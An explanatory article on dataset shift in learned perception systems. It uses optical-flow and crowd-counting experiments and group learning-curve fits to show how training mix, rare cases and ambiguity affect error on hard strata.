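# Covariate shift and rare hard cases in learned perception systems

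## What is covariate shift, and what makes a case rare or hard?

A learned perception system is software that turns raw sensor data into a description of a scene. It may turn a camera image into boxes around cars and pedestrians, a pair of video frames into an estimate of how far each point moved, or a chest X-ray into a diagnosis. Engineers build it from examples rather than handwritten rules. They collect inputs x, label each with the right answer y, and fit a model (today usually a neural network) to reproduce those answers. They then measure its error on examples held back from training. This error is a fair estimate of the error in use only if later inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training data.

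In perception, the training and test distributions often differ. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) call any such difference "dataset shift" in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, and they count biased data collection among its main causes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) add a reason specific to safety-critical systems in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*: some situations, such as near-collisions on the road, are too dangerous or too expensive to record in quantity.

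### Covariate, label and concept shift

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, p(x), while the probability of each answer given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. "Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become common, but the correct label for a pedestrian in a dark image is still "pedestrian".

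Label shift is a change in p(y), the frequency of each label, while p(x|y), the appearance of inputs with a given label, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays of which 0.1% are positive. In January, the share of X-rays it classifies as positive jumps to 5%. Pneumonia has become more common, but infected lungs look the same as before.

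Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. Suppose annotators used to draw one box around a cyclist and bicycle together, but a new rule requires a separate box for each. The correct labels then change for the same street images.

Researchers still do not use these names consistently. In one definition of covariate shift that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected, p(y|x) changes, although the term usually means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes, while Hodge and colleagues use a new class as an example of label shift.

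One can also object to using the term covariate shift for perception at all. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict it to problems where x causes y, and Lipton and colleagues point out that in recognition y causes x, since objects cause the sensor data. On that view, label shift is the natural model. But label shift requires pedestrians to look the same in both settings, and they look different at night than during the day. The annotator's label also usually does depend on the image, because the annotator looked at the image to produce it.

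The objection matters mainly for ambiguous inputs, because treating p(y|x) as fixed is a good approximation for clear ones. Suppose the only objects are pedestrians and signposts, and pedestrians go from 10% of them in training to 50% in deployment. If both are equally likely to produce a particular smudge, the correct probability that the smudge is a pedestrian rises from 10% to 50%. If a pedestrian is 10,000 times likelier than a signpost to produce a particular sharp image, the correct probability rises only from 99.9% to 99.99%.

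Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even though the correct answer for each input has not changed, because real models are approximations that fit best where training examples are dense. Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, argues that a model which had captured the true p(y|x) everywhere would give the same correct predictions whatever happened to p(x). He gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data, which can pass close to most of the points and still be far off in the region where the new inputs fall.

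### New proportions, new kinds, and overlap

It matters a good deal whether deployment changes the proportions of known kinds of input or brings in new kinds. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, describes the training and test data as mixtures of "domains" with different weights. It calls the problem subpopulation shift if every test domain also occurs in training and only the weights differ, and domain generalisation if the test domains are absent from training. In one of its examples, a model that classifies land use from satellite images scores 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, though its training data include both regions.

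A change in the proportions of different kinds of cases is covariate shift in the strict sense when the kind is visible in the input, as the speed of motion mostly is in a video clip. When two kinds produce identical inputs but have different right answers, changing their proportions also changes p(y|x), as happened with the smudge.

Overlap is the condition that every kind of case that occurs in deployment has some chance of appearing in training. Lipton and colleagues note that the problem has no general solution without overlap, because the training data carry no direct evidence about the missing region. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a rare European traffic sign that appears in a handful of training images barely satisfies overlap, but a Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe does not. In Tamang and colleagues' comparison of methods, domain adaptation (changing a model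 for a new setting with data from that setting) assumes overlap, while domain generalisation treats the deployment inputs as entirely unknown.

Even when the training and deployment distributions overlap, a finite dataset can miss scenes that had a chance of appearing. If a kind of scene turns up once in 100,000 images, a random collection of 50,000 images has about a 61% probability of containing none. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their categories cleanly fits a domain that appears in training at very low frequency. Many of the cases that worry builders of perception systems are of this kind.

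### Deployment error as a weighted sum

The mixture view gives a simple formula. Divide the cases into strata, a stratum being a defined subset whose error the tester reports separately. Let q_s be the share of stratum s in deployment and e_s the model's error rate on it. Then

deployment error = Σ_s q_s × e_s

Consider a system whose training set holds 95% slow scenes and 5% fast ones. It errs on 2% of slow scenes and 30% of fast ones. In deployment, 60% of scenes are slow and 40% are fast. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

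| Mix of scenes | Errors from slow scenes | Errors from fast scenes | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix: 95% slow, 5% fast | 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% | 0.05 × 30% = 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Deployment mix: 60% slow, 40% fast | 0.60 × 2% = 1.2% | 0.40 × 30% = 12.0% | 13.2% |

Error nearly quadruples between the training mix and deployment, although the model is unchanged. A developer who tested on held-out scenes from the original collection would have reported a 3.4% error rate in good faith. Fast scenes cause 44% of the errors on the training mix and 91% in deployment. Worst-group error, the error on the stratum where the system does worst, is 30% in both rows.

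The increase of 9.8 points is the change in the share of fast scenes (35 points) times the gap between the two error rates (28 points). If the gap were zero, the change in mix would not affect the overall error. This may explain why researchers sometimes find harmless shifts. Koh and colleagues list several, including object recognition across the driving locations of BDD100K, a large collection of road footage. A shift in p(x) is a reason to measure the error in each stratum, but the size of those errors can't be inferred from the shift.

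The sum is also valid only if fast scenes in deployment resemble those on which the tester measured the 30%. If the deployment scenes are faster still, or the roads are wet, the 30% no longer applies and the tester needs to split the stratum.

### Two effects that are easy to confuse

Changing the deployment mix does not change the model. The stratum errors stay at 2% and 30%, and the total error is 2% plus 0.28 points for each percentage point of fast scenes. Anyone with the stratum errors and a forecast of the mix can calculate the total error without rerunning the model.

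Changing the training mix produces a different model, so the stratum errors also change, by amounts the formula can't predict. Suppose the developer keeps the training set at 10,000 scenes but matches its mix to deployment, so that fast scenes rise from 500 to 4,000 and slow ones fall from 9,500 to 6,000. Error on fast scenes should fall and error on slow scenes may rise, but only an experiment can measure either change. Importance weights, which make some training examples count more than others, also change the stratum errors through training.

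Suppose fast-scene error drops to 12% and slow-scene error rises to 3%. Deployment error is then 0.60 × 3% + 0.40 × 12% = 6.6%, half of what it was. On the old training mix, the new model's error is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 12% = 3.45%, slightly worse than the old model's 3.4%. A team that kept its original test set would conclude that the new data had not helped.

### Rare cases and ambiguous cases

How far the 30% error can fall with additional fast scenes depends on why it is high. A hard case is one on which error is high, whatever the reason. Reasons include a lack of similar training examples and ambiguity in the input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the standard terms. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in the model, which enough data can remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observations.

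*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to the lidar detectors of Waymo, the driverless-car company. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. An oversized truck with an odd outline may be close by and in full view, so that the lidar returns plenty of points and a person looking at them would have no doubt that it is a vehicle. If the detector still misses the truck because its training set held few such shapes, the truck is a rare case, and adding more trucks of this sort to the training set should help.

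A car far down the road, mostly hidden behind a van, may return only five lidar points. A bush might return the same five. Training on thousands of such clusters can teach a model the correct probability that one of them is a car, but it can't supply the missing points.

Class labels do not identify rare cases. An oversized truck is labelled "vehicle" like any saloon car, and a pedestrian in a Halloween costume is labelled "pedestrian". A model's uncertainty does not separate rare cases from ambiguous ones either. Jiang and colleagues trained five detectors that differed only in their random starting point and found that they disagreed on both kinds. They therefore discarded any object with 200 or fewer lidar points or at a distance of 50 metres or more, and treated the remaining disagreements as rare cases. The rule is crude, since it discards an oversized truck at 60 metres, but it was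 good enough for an experiment on which examples are worth labelling.

The ambiguity is "irreducible" only for a given input, and engineers can change the input. A second camera, a denser lidar or the previous ten frames may show clearly that the five points are a car, but more training data of the same kind cannot resolve the ambiguity.

In many strata, both causes contribute to the error. Fast scenes are scarce in the running example, and fast motion also blurs the image. If blur accounted for 10 of the 30 points of error, unlimited fast training scenes could reduce deployment error only to 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 10% = 5.2%, assuming slow scenes stay at 2%. A developer can't determine that split from the 30% alone, and has to either add data and see where the error levels out or have people attempt the task from the same input. The second check is imperfect because people and networks make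 different mistakes.

### When the right answer itself changes

The discussion so far has assumed that p(y|x) is fixed. In perception, this assumption probably fails most often because two groups of annotators follow different rules. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares three collections of street images. Cityscapes labels the cyclist and the bicycle separately, while Waymo's data and nuImages label the pair as one object, each under a different class name. Waymo's single class "vehicle" covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. A model that has learned one set of rules perfectly will make apparent errors when scored under another, and training it on more images with the original labels will only reinforce them.

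Incomplete labels are a bigger problem in crowded scenes than in most others. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports on a new annotation of COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. The original annotators often marked only a few books on a full bookshelf or drew one coarse box, and they often labelled only some of the fruit in a bowl. The new annotation has a box for every item. Under the original labels, a detector that finds every book can be penalized for correct detections, so part of the high error on dense scenes may come from the labels. The interviews in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) suggest how such differences arise. Practitioners described vague guidelines, and one mentioned a taxonomy adopted from the United States.

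Differences in equipment can also break the assumption. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis predictor that fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. Investigators see that the input distribution has changed and reweight the data, but this helps little because the readings need to be calibrated. Storkey raises the same concern about a company that develops recognition software for its own cameras and then wants to sell it for use with others. Butler and colleagues think that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change together, and that pure covariate shift is the exception.

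The remedy has to fit the cause. For mismatched labels, Kennerley and colleagues built a system that converts annotations made under one set of rules to follow another. It raised average precision, a score that combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are right, by up to 4.8 points on a 100-point scale over methods that use model-generated labels without this conversion. Detecting mismatched labels requires labelled examples from deployment, because unlabelled images can reveal a change in p(x) but not in p(y|x). An inexpensive test is to give the same few hundred images to the annotators of both sites and count how often their answers differ.

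## What happens when training holds more fast or more crowded scenes?

The cleanest experiments on how the training mix affects error on each stratum come from optical flow, because researchers in that field generate the training scenes and can set the speed of every object.

### Optical flow and endpoint error

Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between two images of the same scene, usually neighbouring video frames. For each pixel in the first image, a network predicts a displacement (u, v), which is how many pixels that point has moved across and down in the second image. Endpoint error is the distance between the predicted and true displacements. If a point moved by (30, 40) and the network predicts (27, 36), the error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. Researchers usually report the average error over all pixels in a test set.

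Nobody can mark the exact motion of every pixel by hand, so most training data for optical flow are synthetic. In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow*, Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018) worked mainly with FlyingChairs, a set of about 22,000 image pairs. A program pastes pictures of chairs onto photographs of cities and landscapes, then shifts, rotates and scales the chairs and the background a little to make the second image. Because the program sets every movement, the true displacement of each pixel is known, even where a chair covers it in the second image. They tested mainly on Sintel, an open-source animated film whose displacements have roughly the same distribution of sizes as those in FlyingChairs.

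### Doubling and tripling the motion

Mayer and colleagues made two more versions of FlyingChairs, with displacements two and three times as large. They trained a separate copy of FlowNetC on each of the three versions, using three-eighths of its usual width to save computation. They then tested each trained network on all three versions and on the film. The average endpoint errors, in pixels, were as follows.

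| Training data | Tested on ordinary motion | Tested on doubled motion | Tested on tripled motion | Tested on Sintel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Sintel-like) motion | 4.17 | 11.25 | 21.84 | 4.60 |
| Doubled motion | 5.04 | 11.68 | 20.82 | 4.99 |
| Tripled motion | 5.91 | 12.73 | 21.70 | 5.75 |

Mayer and colleagues conclude that it is important for training data to match the displacement distribution of the test set. They call this disappointing, since ideally a network could handle motion of any size. In the Sintel column, training on tripled motion raised the error by 25%, which fits their conclusion.

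The two columns for fast motion do not fit the matching explanation, under which the network trained on the same kind of motion as the test set should have the lowest error. On doubled motion, the network trained on ordinary motion did best. On tripled motion, the matched network beat the one trained on ordinary motion by 0.14 pixels, or less than 1%, and lost to the one trained on doubled motion. The grid has one figure per cell and no spread over repeated training runs, so I wouldn't read anything into a gap that small. The grid does support a lopsided effect, in which training on faster motion than the test set contained reduced accuracy a good deal, but training on slower motion reduced it very little.

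If 60% of deployment looks like the ordinary set and 40% like the tripled one, the weighted sum from the previous section gives the network trained on ordinary motion an average error of 0.60 × 4.17 + 0.40 × 21.84 = 11.2 pixels. The networks trained on doubled and tripled motion would average 11.4 and 12.2. Training on doubled motion lowers the average error only when tripled motion makes up more than 46% of deployment, and training on tripled motion does so only above 93%. A developer facing such a deployment would more naturally train on a blend of ordinary and tripled motion, which the grid does not include. There was no improvement here comparable to that in the running example, where fast-scene error fell from 30% to 12% once the training set held eight times as many fast scenes.

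The fast training data helped so little because fast motion was hard for this network for some reason besides scarcity. Even with matched training, doubling the motion multiplied the error by 2.8 and tripling it multiplied the error by 5.2. One reason may be that FlyingChairs images are only 512 by 384 pixels, so larger displacements push more of the scene out of view. Those points have no match in the second image, and more training data can't restore them. Another may be that FlowNetC compares patches of the two images over a limited range, because searching in two dimensions takes a lot of computation. A different network might get around that limit, but more examples might not. We can't tell from the grid how much each reason contributed.

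### Where the error falls

An average over a whole film can hide differences between speeds. Mayer and colleagues also split one comparison by size of displacement, but it is between training on FlyingChairs and training on FlyingThings3D, not between the doubled and tripled sets. FlyingThings3D is more varied than FlyingChairs, with true three-dimensional motion and relatively few small displacements. Each entry below is a contribution to the average error on Sintel, so the entries for all ranges add up to the total, apart from rounding.

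| Displacement | Trained on FlyingChairs | Trained on FlyingThings3D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 pixels | 0.87 | 1.46 | +0.59 |
| 10 to 40 pixels | 1.22 | 1.56 | +0.34 |
| 40 to 160 pixels | 2.07 | 2.33 | +0.26 |
| Over 160 pixels | 0.51 | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| All | 4.67 | 5.76 | +1.09 |

(The paper prints the first difference as 0.49, evidently a mistake.) These numbers are the products q_s × e_s from the previous section, each stratum's share times its error. The 0.51 for the fastest pixels is small because the film has few such pixels, and it does not mean that the network handled them well.

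Training on FlyingThings3D cut the fastest pixels' contribution to the error by about 18%, so here the different training data did help on fast motion. But that lowered the error over the whole film by only 0.09 pixels, while worse results on motions under 10 pixels raised it by 0.59. More than half of the total gap comes from slow motion, of which FlyingThings3D has few examples.

Mayer and colleagues point out that displacement sizes cannot explain the whole difference in performance. FlyingThings3D has plenty of motion between 40 and 160 pixels, yet the network trained on it did worse in that range too. The two datasets also differ in objects, lighting and type of motion, any of which could matter.

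### Training on one speed range only

Schuster, Wolf and Gadot (2016) ran a more direct test in *Optical Flow Requires Multiple Strategies (but only one network)*, removing one speed range from training. Their system, adapted from an earlier one called PatchBatch, estimates motion in two steps. A network first turns the patch of image around each pixel into a list of 512 numbers, called a descriptor. A search then looks for the patch in the second frame with the most similar descriptor.

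They measured the descriptors by counting distractors. A distractor is a wrong patch within 25 pixels of the true match whose descriptor is closer to the original patch's descriptor than the true match's is. Fewer distractors make the true match easier to find. The count can't be compared directly with Mayer's figures, which are endpoint errors, but it does show whether a change in the training data helps or hurts. The images came from KITTI, a collection of real road scenes filmed from a car. The last column of the table gives results for a change to the training method, explained below.

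| True displacement (pixels) | Trained on all motions | Trained on motions under 30 pixels | Trained on motions over 30 pixels | All motions, modified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 2.32 | 2.46 | 3.03 | 1.41 |
| 5–10 | 7.32 | 6.91 | 9.07 | 5.57 |
| 10–20 | 5.32 | 5.25 | 5.64 | 3.07 |
| 20–30 | 9.38 | 8.57 | 10.29 | 6.31 |
| 30–45 | 25.21 | 26.39 | 24.74 | 15.60 |
| 45–60 | 50.43 | 51.76 | 46.81 | 28.52 |
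| 60–90 | 67.32 | 65.15 | 56.69 | 43.46 |
| Over 90 | 216.39 | 209.40 | 199.61 | 127.65 |

Compared with training on everything, specialising in fast motion reduced the number of distractors by 16% for motions between 60 and 90 pixels but increased it by 31% for motions under 5 pixels. One would expect this trade-off, but Mayer's grid mostly did not show it on its fast side.

Some of the smaller differences look like noise. For motions above 60 pixels, the network trained only on slow motion beat the all-motion network by about 3%, for no obvious reason. Performance also varies far more with speed than with training set. Even the fast-motion specialist left about 200 distractors per patch above 90 pixels, compared with 3 below 5 pixels.

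Schuster and colleagues attribute the trade-off to slow and fast motion needing different strategies. A slow-moving patch barely changes, so the descriptor should pick up tiny differences between it and its neighbours. A fast-moving patch often changes in background, viewing angle, lighting and size, and the descriptor should ignore much of that change. A network trained on one kind of motion will get the balance between detecting and ignoring differences wrong for the other.

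Schuster and colleagues then found a way to make one network better at matching both slow and fast patches. During training, the network sees a patch, its true match and a wrong match, and learns to place the true match closer. The original method always took the wrong match from within 8 pixels of the true one. They instead took it from further away when the true displacement was larger, so the network no longer had to learn, for fast patches, the fine discrimination that suits slow ones. Distractors fell in every range (final column of the table), by 39% for the slowest motions and 41% for the fastest, without any change in the mix of speeds. As a check, they reversed the rule and gave slow patches the distant wrong matches. The search then placed 14.5% of pixels more than 3 pixels off, compared with 7.7% for the original method and 6.6% for the new one.

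I think this is the best evidence in the section that the trade-off between slow-scene and fast-scene accuracy depends partly on the training method. So a team that sees slow-scene error rise after adding fast scenes has not necessarily reached a limit.

### Replacing slow motion and adding fast motion

Tripling every displacement adds fast examples but removes slow ones, whereas a team that collects more data usually keeps what it already has. Le, Nimbhorkar and colleagues (2020) tested something closer to adding data in *Automatic Generation of Dense Non-rigid Optical Flow*. They cut moving objects out of 6,000 frames of real video, estimated how each object had changed shape between two frames, and used that deformation to build training pairs with known flow. Pairing each frame with its neighbour gives small motions, and pairing it with a frame two or more steps later gives larger ones.

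They added these larger steps to the training set while keeping the smaller ones. Error on a held-out part of Sintel fell to 5.06 pixels as they added steps of up to five frames, then changed little as they added larger ones. They conclude that the training and test distributions don't need to match strictly for the best performance.

The training set also grew with each addition, so some of the gain could come from size alone. Le and colleagues answer that all the objects and textures came from the same 6,000 frames and only the displacements were new. That is fair, but they did not train on an equally large set with Sintel's own displacement distribution, which they would need to do to test the matching claim. Their wider frame steps also introduced more errors in the estimated deformations, which may be why the gains stopped. Their result is still compatible with Mayer's, because fast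 examples did no harm on average when the slow ones stayed in the set.

A training set can hold too many fast scenes, even for a better network. Kwon, Kim and Oh (2023), in *The Devil in the Details*, trained RAFT, a later design that refines its flow estimate in repeated steps, on three synthetic sets of 20,000 pairs each. The sets differed only in how far the foreground objects moved. In one, every distance from 0 to 150 pixels was equally likely, so a third of the objects moved more than 100 pixels. In another, the distances followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about 20 pixels, and fewer than 1% exceeded 100. The third used the bell-shaped distribution from FlyingChairs.

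| Distances moved by foreground objects | Error on Sintel | Error on KITTI 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 150 pixels | 3.39 | 14.11 |
| FlyingChairs recipe | 2.63 | 12.57 |
| Exponential | 2.55 | 10.31 |

Training on the uniform set gave the worst results on both tests, including KITTI, where a moving car makes large displacements common. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the excess of very large motions, which real scenes rarely contain. They don't break the error down by speed, so we don't know whether the uniform set helped on the fastest pixels. Still, the result is a reason for caution about training on equal numbers of examples at every speed.

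### Kinds of motion that training lacked

Adding a missing kind of motion to the training set had a larger effect than changing its mix of speeds, as the experiments above did. Mayer and colleagues trained networks on random shapes that only slid across the image, then added rotation, then changes of size. Rotation left the error on KITTI about the same (17.90 pixels before, 18.07 after), while changes of size reduced it to 15.48 pixels. KITTI was filmed from a moving car, so the main motion is the road ahead growing in the image as the car approaches, and rotation is rare.

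Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern with RAFT. Adding rotation lowered the error on Sintel from 2.55 to 2.33 pixels but raised it on KITTI from 10.31 to 12.09. Adding changes of size lowered the error on both, to 1.98 on Sintel and 7.17 on KITTI. Two groups got this result five years apart with different networks and different synthetic scenes, which is reassuring.

The overlap condition explains this. A network trained without examples of growing objects has to extrapolate to them, and adding a modest number can help a great deal. Once the training set covers a kind of motion, making that motion more common may help much less. The rotation result also shows that adding a new kind of motion that rarely occurs in deployment can make the network slightly worse.

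### Training order and newer models

Mayer and colleagues suggest that the training schedule, meaning the order in which a network is trained on different datasets, can remove most of the sensitivity to displacement. They trained FlowNetC on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D in several ways and measured the error on Sintel after the same two phases of training.

| Order of training | Error on Sintel (pixels) |
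|---|---|
| FlyingChairs throughout | 4.15 |
| FlyingThings3D throughout | 4.93 |
| Both mixed together in equal parts | 4.25 |
| FlyingThings3D, then FlyingChairs | 4.60 |
| FlyingChairs, then FlyingThings3D | 4.05 |

The same two datasets gave errors between 4.05 and 4.60 depending only on the order. Mixing them was slightly worse than leaving FlyingThings3D out. Mayer and colleagues think the network learns to find matching points from the simple scenes before complicated three-dimensional motion can interfere. The explanation is plausible, but the figures are averages over the film, so they don't show whether the better order helped on fast motion in particular.

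Changing the architecture made a bigger difference. Kwon and colleagues trained three networks on their own dataset and tested them on Sintel. FlowNetC had an error of 4.48 pixels, PWC-Net (a design from 2018) 2.94, and RAFT 1.98. No choice of displacements in Mayer's grid came close to halving the error. This is a reason for caution in applying the grid's results on fast motion today, since they come from a small version of a network that newer designs have long outperformed.

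*FAST* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an optical-flow model that builds on a large pretrained image model. Only about 11% of its roughly 5.7 million training image pairs contain moving objects. The rest show static scenes from two camera positions, some close together and some far apart. To keep static scenes from dominating training, Zhang and colleagues draw equally from three groups: moving scenes, static scenes with nearby cameras, and static scenes with distant cameras. Moving scenes therefore make up a third of the training samples, about three times their share of the dataset.

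The static pairs also helped on moving scenes. Adding them to the 0.6 million moving pairs lowered the error on KITTI from 2.13 to 2.05 pixels. The error on Sintel fell more, from 1.04 to 0.83, but the training data included Sintel, so the KITTI result is more reliable. Even in a static scene, a moving camera makes every pixel of a building move across the image, sometimes a long way, and a network can learn from this how to match points over large distances.

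An earlier comparison in the same series of tests shows how much the right kind of scene can still matter. Training on about 70,000 pairs from FlyingThings3D alone gave an error of 6.24 pixels on KITTI. Training on 0.5 million pairs that included Virtual KITTI, a synthetic imitation of KITTI's streets, reduced it to 2.15. On the version of Sintel without added blur and haze, the error barely changed (1.05 and 1.06). The training set's size and content both changed, but if size alone explained the improvement, the error on Sintel should have fallen as well.

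Even this model still handles fast motion poorly. On the KITTI benchmark, it gets 4.0% of background pixels wrong and 12.7% of foreground pixels, which are mostly other vehicles. CrocoFlow, an earlier model, gets 5.9% of foreground pixels wrong. This may be partly because the newer model had no special training for KITTI, while rival methods often do. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to large foreground motions that carry objects out of the picture, and they suggest training on more varied moving scenes. That may help, since a network can learn how cars usually continue once part of them is out of sight. But the network would have to infer the motion of the hidden parts instead of matching them, so I expect the gains to run out sooner than for points that stay in view.

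### Sparse and dense crowds

The same question arises for density in crowd counting. A counting network usually predicts a density map, an image whose values add up to the number of people. The ShanghaiTech dataset has two parts, and part A shows much denser crowds than part B. In the standard test of a change in density, researchers train a network on one part and test it on the other without any adaptation.

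In *L2HCount*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2025) focus on going from sparse scenes to dense ones, where they note that many existing methods lose a lot of accuracy. Their explanation resembles Schuster's account of motion. In a sparse scene, each person is clearly visible, so the network learns what a whole person looks like. In a dense scene, heads are tiny and hide each other, so the network needs to learn a different pattern.

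Going from dense training scenes to sparse test scenes should be easier than the reverse, because the training data overlaps more with the test data. Xu and colleagues observe that a photograph of a dense crowd often has sparse regions too, because perspective spreads out the people near the camera. Dense training scenes therefore include some sparse patches, while sparse training scenes may include no packed ones.

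The two directions are hard to compare using the usual measure, the average error in people, because it tends to grow with the size of the crowd. A network that misses 10% of everyone would be off by 50 people in a crowd of 500 and by 12 in a crowd of 120. Judged by raw error, dense scenes would look about four times harder, even though the network missed the same share of people in both. Dividing the error by the size of the crowd removes this effect.

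Chen, Xia and Wang (2026), in *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting*, note that collections differ in viewpoint, layout, lighting and background clutter as well as density, and that such conditions vary even within a single collection. Their method groups the training images by visual style and encourages the network to learn features that work across the groups. They report clear gains when training on part B and testing on QNRF, another collection with dense crowds. This suggests that part of the loss in such transfers comes from appearance rather than the number of people, so the ShanghaiTech test is weaker evidence about density than Mayer's grid is about speed.

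Xu and colleagues come closer to changing density alone. They shift a sparse image sideways in both directions and blend the two copies, which doubles the number of people and makes heads overlap. The blended image needs no new hand labeling, since each marked head shifts with its copy. This helps because dense scenes are the slowest to label by hand, as annotators have to keep enlarging the image to find the heads.

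The blended images are blurred, with background showing through people's heads, and they no longer look like sparse scenes. To deal with the blur, Xu and colleagues use features from the original sharp image to guide the network as it learns from the blended one. They also give the network separate stores of learned patterns for sparse and dense crowds, and it draws on both for every image. As with motion, they found that training had to keep the easy cases while adding the hard ones, and a single crowd photograph often contains both.

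## How does error on a rare case fall as examples of it are added?

The experiments on motion and crowds each compared a few training sets. To plan data collection, a developer needs a curve that relates the error on a stratum to the number of training examples from that stratum.

### A formula for one group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, fitted such curves to five datasets. They call a stratum a group, and they model its error as

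error on group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total number from all groups. The other symbols are constants, which Rolf and colleagues estimated by training on many subsets of different sizes and mixes. The term in n_g covers what a model can learn only from the group itself, such as the outline of a pushchair, while the term in n covers what it can learn from examples of any kind, such as how shadows fall. The floor δ is error that more data of the same sort can't remove, such as the part of the fast-scene error caused by blur.

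Suppose a training set has 100,000 scenes, of which 1,000 (1%) belong to a group with an error of 30%. Suppose also that 20 percentage points of that error come from the group's own count, 5 from the total count and 5 from the floor, and that p and q are both 0.5.

| What the team adds | New scenes to label | Own-count term | Total-count term | Floor | Error on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
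| Nothing | 0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 30.0% |
| As many again from the group | 1,000 | 14.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.1% |
| As many again from everything else | 99,000 | 20.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 28.5% |
| As many again of everything | 100,000 | 14.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 22.7% |

Doubling the number of examples of the rare case reduces error on it by about four-fifths as much as doubling the whole dataset, and requires labelling only 1% as many new scenes. It may not reduce recording by nearly as much, because a team that can't seek out the rare case might have to record 100,000 new scenes to find 1,000 examples of it.

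How quickly the own-count term falls as examples are added depends heavily on the exponent p. When p is 0.5, doubling the group's examples cuts the term by 29%, and halving the term takes four times as many examples. When p is 0.1, doubling the examples cuts the term by only 7%, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many.

### The fitted exponents

Two of the five datasets contain images. CIFAR-4 contains small photographs of birds, horses, cars and planes, and the model decides whether the subject travels by air or land. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, which the model classifies as benign or malignant. The others are Goodreads (predicting a book's rating from its review), Mooc (predicting who completes an online course) and Adult (predicting income from census data).

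| Dataset and group | Own-count exponent p | Cut in own-count term when the group doubles | Total-count exponent q |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4, animals | 0.47 | 28% | no effect found |
| CIFAR-4, vehicles | 0.54 | 31% | no effect found |
| ISIC, patients 55 and over | 0.20 | 13% | no effect found |
| ISIC, patients under 55 | 0.13 | 9% | 0.30 |
| Goodreads, history | 0.074 | 5% | 0.37 |
| Goodreads, fantasy | 0.020 | 1% | 0.39 |
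| Mooc, less education | 0.14 | 9% | 0.63 |
| Mooc, more education | 0.068 | 5% | 0.61 |
| Adult, women | 0.018 | 1% | 0.59 |
| Adult, men | 0.21 | 14% | 0.50 |

In the fit to CIFAR-4, going from 500 to 1,000 animal pictures lowers the error on animals from about 20% to 14%, and extra vehicle pictures make no difference. In the three datasets without images, the total number of examples affects a group's error more than the number from that group. A perception team should probably expect results closer to those for images, though two small image tasks are weak evidence for that.

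Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the individual fitted constants, because quite different values can fit the same data. In the Goodreads fits, history reviews get a floor of 0.41, while fantasy reviews get a floor of practically zero and an exponent of 0.020. With an exponent that small, the term for the number of fantasy reviews falls only from 0.33 to 0.31 as that number grows from 2,500 to 50,000, so it behaves like a floor too. A developer whose curve has flattened often can't tell from the curve alone whether the case is rare and improving very slowly or hard and no longer improving.

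Error on some groups also changes very little with their share of the training data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) disputes the common assumption that under-represented or poorly performing groups always benefit from more examples. It proposes predicting a group's sensitivity from how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation. If this holds for detectors, a team could check separability before paying for new data.

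### Kinds of case that appear once

The fits apply only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 examples. Many odd objects on the road appear in a training set only once or twice, which is too few for the fits to apply.

Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a good learner has to memorise rare examples. By his definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to do so after training on the same data without it. A model that memorises labels may learn some that are wrong, but Feldman argues that the main obstacle to accuracy is usually a shortage of rare examples rather than noise in the labels.

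Suppose 20% of road scenes contain something unusual, divided equally among 2,000 kinds, so that each kind turns up once in 10,000 scenes on average. A random training set of 10,000 scenes will miss about 736 kinds, contain another 736 exactly once, and contain the other 528 more than once. The kinds that appear once in the training set will make up 7.4% of scenes in deployment. A learner that treats every one-off as noise will probably fail on most of those scenes, while one that memorises them has a chance of recognising the next example.

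From a single example, a learner can't determine whether that kind of case occurs once in 10,000 scenes or once in ten million, and memorising the rarer kind is nearly useless. But when the distribution has a long tail, enough of the kinds that appear only once in the training data are the more frequent ones that ignoring them all noticeably reduces accuracy.

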